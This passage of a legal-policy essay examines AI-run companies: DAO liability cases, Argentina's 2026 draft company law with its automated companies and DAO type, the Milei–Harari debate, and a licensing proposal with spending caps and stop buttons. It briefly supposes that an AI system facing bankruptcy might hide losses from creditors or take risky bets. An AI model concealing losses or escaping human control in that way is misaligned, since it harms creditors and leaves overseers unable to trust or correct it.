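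Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC statutes, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern treated this as a default rule that the operating agreement could change. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), doubted that courts would accept Bayern's reading. His doubt is reasonable, because legislators made LLCs flexible for the benefit of their owners. But a founder who remains the sole member and never looks at the company leaves the program in control just as effectively as one who withdraws.

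Lynn LoPucki took Bayern's argument as a warning. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies without human controllers will do best in crime and other antisocial business, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. A company also gives software a legal identity that lets it trade without revealing that no human is in charge. LoPucki doubts that any one government could stop this, because companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, states compete to register them, and registrars often do not know who controls them.

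The prediction about crime is speculative, but the point about registrars is sound. The UK's identity checks on directors, described earlier, address part of the problem by confirming that a director exists, but they do not show whether the director makes any decisions.

### DAOs and the cost of not registering

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body governed through code on a shared digital ledger. People usually join by buying tokens that let them vote on proposals, and programs called smart contracts carry out the results. Many DAOs use no AI, but they raise the same question of who is responsible for a decision that software carries out.

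In 2021, Wyoming began letting DAOs register as a kind of LLC. As enacted, the statute allowed a DAO's members or its algorithm to manage it. An algorithmically managed DAO could register only if someone could update its smart contracts, a useful condition because it lets people correct faults in the code. Members owed the DAO no fiduciary duties unless its own documents imposed them. If a Wyoming DAO had made the £40m purchase in the worked case, its creditors might therefore have found no member in breach of any duty.

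In the United States, members of an unregistered DAO may be personally liable for its debts. Under partnership law, people who run a business together for profit as co-owners are partners even if they never intended to be, and each is liable for all the partnership's debts. In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost about $1.7m in a hack sued the DAO and several people and firms behind it. A federal court in California held that they had plausibly alleged a general partnership among the holders of the DAO's governance tokens. In *Samuels v Lido DAO* (2024), another federal court in California let similar claims proceed against three investment firms and dismissed those against a fourth. Both courts were deciding only whether the claims could continue, and neither ordered any member to pay.

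Ooki DAO had no registered address when the US derivatives regulator sued it, so a court let the regulator deliver the papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Nobody defended the case, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542.

Registration therefore gives creditors a defendant with a name and an address, but it also removes the members' personal liability. If the business in the worked case had been an unregistered DAO with two wealthy investment funds among its partners, the creditors could have claimed their whole £20m shortfall from the funds.

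### What the Argentine government's bill allows

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace its company law on 29 May 2026. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* notes that current law does not provide for a company without persons, whether human beings or companies represented by human beings. The official draft of the bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), signed on 28 May, is more complicated than the frequent description of it as abolishing that requirement.

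The law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* rightly distinguishes between two arrangements in the draft. Any type of company can be labeled "automated", while the DAO is a new company type with its own rules.

| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Article 14, plus the rules for its company type | Articles 258 to 265 |
| Members | One or more persons | Holders whose identity the system must record |
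| Administrators | Humans or companies, at least by default | No express requirement |
| Human legal representative | Depends on the company type | At least one |
| Liability for harm the software causes | The company, with its own assets | The DAO, with its own assets |

#### Automated companies

Under Article 14, a company is automated if it carries on its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its constitution and include "Automatizada" in its name.

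The label would warn suppliers, but a company could avoid it by giving one employee a necessary daily task. The label also would not cover companies that employ many people but let an AI system make their largest decisions, and neither would the definition in the rival SIMOSO bill.

Article 102 of the bill matters more for ordinary companies because it would expressly allow the administrators of any company to use AI to carry out operations or take decisions. The administrators would remain liable and would still have to configure the system and supervise its results, but the bill would not require a human to review any particular decision before it takes effect.

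Argentina's draft bill does not support the report in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) that AI agents could own and operate a company with no shareholders. Article 1 requires one or more persons to form a company, and Article 10 requires its constitution to identify the members. But a member can be another company, and Article 24 lets one single-member company own another, so the nearest human owner may be several companies away.

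Article 88 also puts one or more human or corporate administrators in charge. A corporate administrator must appoint one human to do the job permanently, and a DAO cannot be an administrator.

Founders may be able to avoid Article 88 by forming a simplified share company, a type meant to be quick to set up. The general rules apply to such a company only if its founders have not agreed otherwise. The founders may also design its management structure and waive some of the administrators' duties to the company. A founder could argue that this allows an AI system to manage the company without an administrator. A court might well disagree, since the liability rules presuppose that administrators exist, but Article 2 requires courts to read mandatory rules narrowly. If the government wants a human in every automated company, it should make Article 88 expressly mandatory.

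#### The DAO company type

Article 260 requires the DAO to have human legal representatives, who bind it in acts that need human intervention. It does not require human administrators, although some Argentine commentary claims that they must be human. Article 258 lets the DAO's protocol, its technical and governance rules, determine how it makes decisions. The general rule on administrators applies only where it is compatible with this company type, and it is hard to reconcile with a DAO governed entirely by code.

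The representatives are liable only for harm they cause intentionally, by abusing their powers, or by breaking the law, the DAO's constitution or their instructions. A representative who carelessly ignores a bad purchase may therefore not be liable.

Under Article 262, the promoter, who signs the founding document and sets up the DAO, is liable without limit for obligations incurred in forming and registering it, such as a lawyer's bill. Once registered, the DAO takes over the obligations the promoter legitimately incurred, and the promoter is released from them. Accounts of this liability also seem to conflict, but Article 262 supports both The Next Web's emphasis on unlimited liability at formation and legal commentary's emphasis on its end at registration.

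The promoter's unlimited liability does not cover the DAO's later trading. The Next Web reports that critics worry this liability may offer little protection once the DAO makes decisions nobody fully understands. Article 262 gives creditors no claim against the promoter for those decisions.

#### Registration without a licence

The draft gives officials little control over any of these companies. Article 2 bars registrars and supervisory authorities from issuing rulings that restrict the law's provisions or attach conditions to them. A registrar must add a simplified share company to the register within 24 hours of its application, after checking only the formalities.

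The public file on each company would contain no financial information, so a supplier could not use it to check whether an automated company can pay its bills. Members may set the company's capital as they please. Unlike SIMOSO, Article 14 requires neither insurance nor records of the system's decisions.

The DAO rules are stricter in some respects. A DAO must keep records that let someone reconstruct its finances at any later time, and its system must link every holding to an identified person. If it has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering authority, one of its human representatives must become its compliance officer. But inspectors would need a court order to see any part of the protocol that is protected as intellectual property or a trade secret, which could include the part that explains a disputed payment.

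### Milei, Harari and the Senate

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a company without a clearly accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. According to The Next Web, Harari replied that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

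Milei answered in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), an official statement of 18 June. He mainly argues that legal personality attaches assets to an activity. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he reasons, their victims have even more need of assets they can claim. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have a claim on a company's net worth than "no protection at all".

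Milei's argument is valid if the alternative is software with no legal owner. But an ordinary company with a human board also has assets, and its creditors can pursue the directors as well. The argument therefore supports putting AI systems inside companies, but not removing the humans from those companies. It also depends on the company having assets to claim, and the draft sets no minimum specifically for automated companies.

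Milei also accuses Harari of inconsistency. Harari argued that an AI system will behave recklessly because nobody can send it to prison, but also that it will do everything it can to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei replies that an AI with so much to lose should be more cautious than a human executive.

This is a fair reply to Harari, but a weak basis for a law. Nobody has shown that AI systems in general fear bankruptcy, and the owners of a failed company can run the same model in a new company the next day. Even a system that did fear bankruptcy might hide its losses from creditors or take risky bets to recover them, as human managers of failing companies sometimes do.

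Milei is more persuasive on the historical comparison. The Dutch East India Company could govern and keep an army because the state delegated those powers to it. A company under the Argentine bill would have neither power, and a court could seize its assets or dissolve it. However, Article 17 allows dissolution for unlawful conduct only if the company's continuing and main business is criminal, so one illegal share sale by an otherwise lawful company would not be grounds for dissolving it.

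The Senate's General Legislation Committee heard Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as seeing no reason to think AI-run companies would be less safe. There was little evidence for or against this, since no country had tested them on a large scale. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that senators and others raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. In an opinion article, *Milei vs. Harari*, Tomeo (2026) warned against using innovation as an excuse to weaken principles that had worked for decades.

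The committee returned to the bill on 11 August, and the government soon gave way on the bill's most disputed feature. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that this person could be a human or a company, and that Bullrich wanted the administration of automated companies to include at least one company competent to control the automated systems.

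Article 88 already requires a human or corporate administrator by default, so the change is smaller than the headlines suggested. It could close the possible loophole for simplified share companies, and it would add a test of competence. It would affect DAOs most, if the new wording covers them. Bullrich's announcement, as El Día reports it, concerned competence and responsibility, not financial resources, so a competent company with £1,000 in the bank could be the responsible person.

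The bill was still in committee on 20 August 2026, with more hearings expected. That day, the senate of Corrientes province objected to another part of it in *Resolución Nº 14*, which asks the province's national senators to seek changes to provisions that impose procedures and deadlines on provincial registries. Those registries would handle the new companies' applications, so their cooperation matters even if Congress settles the argument about AI.

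### The case for AI directors

Supporters of AI in top management make several proposals. An AI system could join the board of an ordinary company, a company could operate with no human managers, or the AI system could become a legal person with its own property. The arguments for these proposals overlap, but an argument for one may not support another.

The usual argument for an AI director starts with competence, because a system can read every contract and every set of accounts, which no part-time director can do. John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), expect AI to replace human boards first in subsidiaries with very limited functions. Starting there is sensible because a parent company can compare results across many similar subsidiaries. Good results there would be weak evidence for letting the same system choose acquisitions, where results are few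 and slow to appear. The businesses that AI agents have run so far, such as the shop and café described earlier, do not provide the missing evidence.

Supporters also argue that software is more loyal than people because it has no salary or career to protect and no friends among the suppliers. This would be an advantage, since much of company law exists to stop directors enriching themselves. But whoever configures the system can build their own interests into it, and an outsider may be able to manipulate it. For example, a dominant shareholder who wants a board to favour certain sellers may find it easier to change an instruction than to persuade human directors.

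The next premise is that directors need not be human. Companies already serve as directors in the UK, and Argentina's draft would allow corporate administrators. In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed that companies should be able to hire a firm as their whole board. Such a firm has a reputation, a bank account and usually insurance. An AI system has none of these unless someone provides them, so the comparison better supports appointing a well-funded firm that uses AI than appointing the AI system itself.

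The last premise is that something can replace the threats that keep human directors careful. A fine has no effect on a system that owns nothing, and disqualifying a model from one company does not stop another from using a copy. Supporters can point out that developers can retrain a system that misbehaves, whereas a fined human may not improve. But developers have a reason to pay for retraining only if customers leave or the law makes them liable.

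Owners have the same problem, because limited liability already leaves the larger losses to creditors, and a company without human directors would have nobody on its board to sue. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore expect the law on such companies to focus less on relations inside the company and more on preventing harm to outsiders.

Making the AI system a legal person would add little here. People it harmed could recover compensation from it only if someone had given it money, and a company can already hold that money. Legal personality could even hurt them if the company argued that the AI system alone was responsible for their losses. A legislature can therefore let AI systems run companies while still treating the systems as property.

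### Is a registered company easier to hold to account?

Defenders of registration reply that AI-run businesses will exist even if the law refuses to recognise them. Some will operate as unregistered software, perhaps from several countries at once, and their victims will have nobody to sue. A registered company has an official address, a representative and assets in its own name, so a claimant can sue it and a court can freeze its bank account.

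The Ooki case supports the point about finding a defendant, because the US regulator served the organization partly through the help chat box on its website. Under the Argentine draft, that would be unnecessary, since a notice sent to a company's registered electronic address binds the company.

Freezing and dissolving the company are less certain remedies because a court order, which a bank would obey, does not by itself stop a smart contract that controls digital tokens. The draft does not expressly require the DAO's human representative to hold the passwords needed to stop it, so a court could legally dissolve the DAO while its code continued to make payments. Wyoming's original condition was better here because it required that someone be able to update an algorithmically managed DAO's code.

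Registration also attracts mainly people who want to obey the law. A business set up to defraud people will stay unregistered if that is safer, or register and keep its assets elsewhere. The argument for registration is therefore good for honest businesses that later fail, but weak for the criminal ones LoPucki feared. A legislature can strengthen it by forbidding banks to open accounts for unregistered AI-run businesses.

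### Who pays for the £40m purchase?

Suppose the company in the worked case were Argentine and the draft were law. The company would probably not count as automated if it had staff, but Article 102 would let its three directors use the system to buy businesses. They would have broken their duty to supervise it by ignoring it for eight months. If they had also set no price limit, they would probably have broken their duty to configure it properly.

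The express duty to configure would strengthen the claim over careless deployment described earlier. Article 101 protects good-faith business decisions only if the administrator had enough information and followed a proper procedure, and the directors had no information about this purchase.

If the company goes bankrupt, the official in charge of the bankruptcy can sue the directors. If that official does not, creditors can bring the claim individually. This puts them in a better position than under English law, where they usually depend on the liquidator. But the directors are liable only if they were at fault, and they have only £1m between them.

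Shareholders normally lose no more than they have promised to invest, but Article 26 requires members or controllers who harm the company intentionally or carelessly to compensate it. If a parent company had chosen the system without testing it and imposed it on the board, the parent might owe the full £35m.

The table assumes that the claimants prove fault and causation wherever the draft requires them, and that the same figures apply to each form of company.

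| Situation | Who pays, apart from the company | Creditors' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company using AI | Three directors with £1m | £19m |
| Automated company with a corporate administrator that has no assets | The administrator's human representative, with £0.5m | £19.5m |
| DAO whose human representative was only careless | Nobody | £20m |
| Any of these companies, with a careless parent that can pay | The parent | None |

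The last row may not apply to every DAO, since the general rules cover DAOs only where those rules fit. In the other rows, the creditors bear nearly all of the £20m. Bullrich's amendment would add a defendant in the third row, but it would reduce the shortfall only by what that defendant owned.

Article 14 could help the people who bought the shares the system sold using confidential information. If the company counted as automated, it would have to pay from its assets for harm its systems cause. The article does not mention fault or knowledge, so the buyers could argue that they need not prove what any human knew. However, if they claimed £1m after the disastrous purchase, they would share £25m of assets with other creditors owed £45m, and would recover about £0.54m.

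### Turning registration into a licence

Whether a company needs a licence should depend on what its AI system can do, not on whether it has employees. Any company whose system can commit it to large transactions without live human review would need one, including the company in the worked case. The regulator could then require capital or insurance, a spending cap and a supervisor with a working stop button, and withdraw the licence if the company stopped meeting those conditions.

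The regulator could also expand a system's authority gradually. Suppose a new licence lets a system commit £100,000 between human reviews, and the limit doubles after each year of satisfactory audits. The limit would pass £40m after nine years. Some companies would find that too slow, and the regulator could raise the limit faster for a system that passed difficult tests, including attempts by testers to deceive it. A major new version of the model should not automatically inherit the old limit, because the earlier audits tested a different system.

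Before granting the licence, the regulator should make the company show that a named human can stop every payment, including payments by smart contract. The company should also file a plan for running the business without the AI system. Otherwise a regulator may hesitate to withdraw the licence from a company with hundreds of employees, because no one would be able to pay them.

Licensing requires a regulator with staff who can test these systems, and applicants would have to pay for those staff. Suppliers may treat a licence as a promise that the company is safe and stop making their own checks. The public register should therefore show the system's current spending limit and the company's latest assets and debts, so that suppliers can decide how much credit to give.

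Like a ban, the licence requirement should cover foreign companies that do substantial business in the country. Local banks should refuse payments above a set size from an unlicensed system. The payment rule would not affect a foreign company that banks elsewhere, but local suppliers could at least check whether the company had a licence and ask for payment in advance if it did not.
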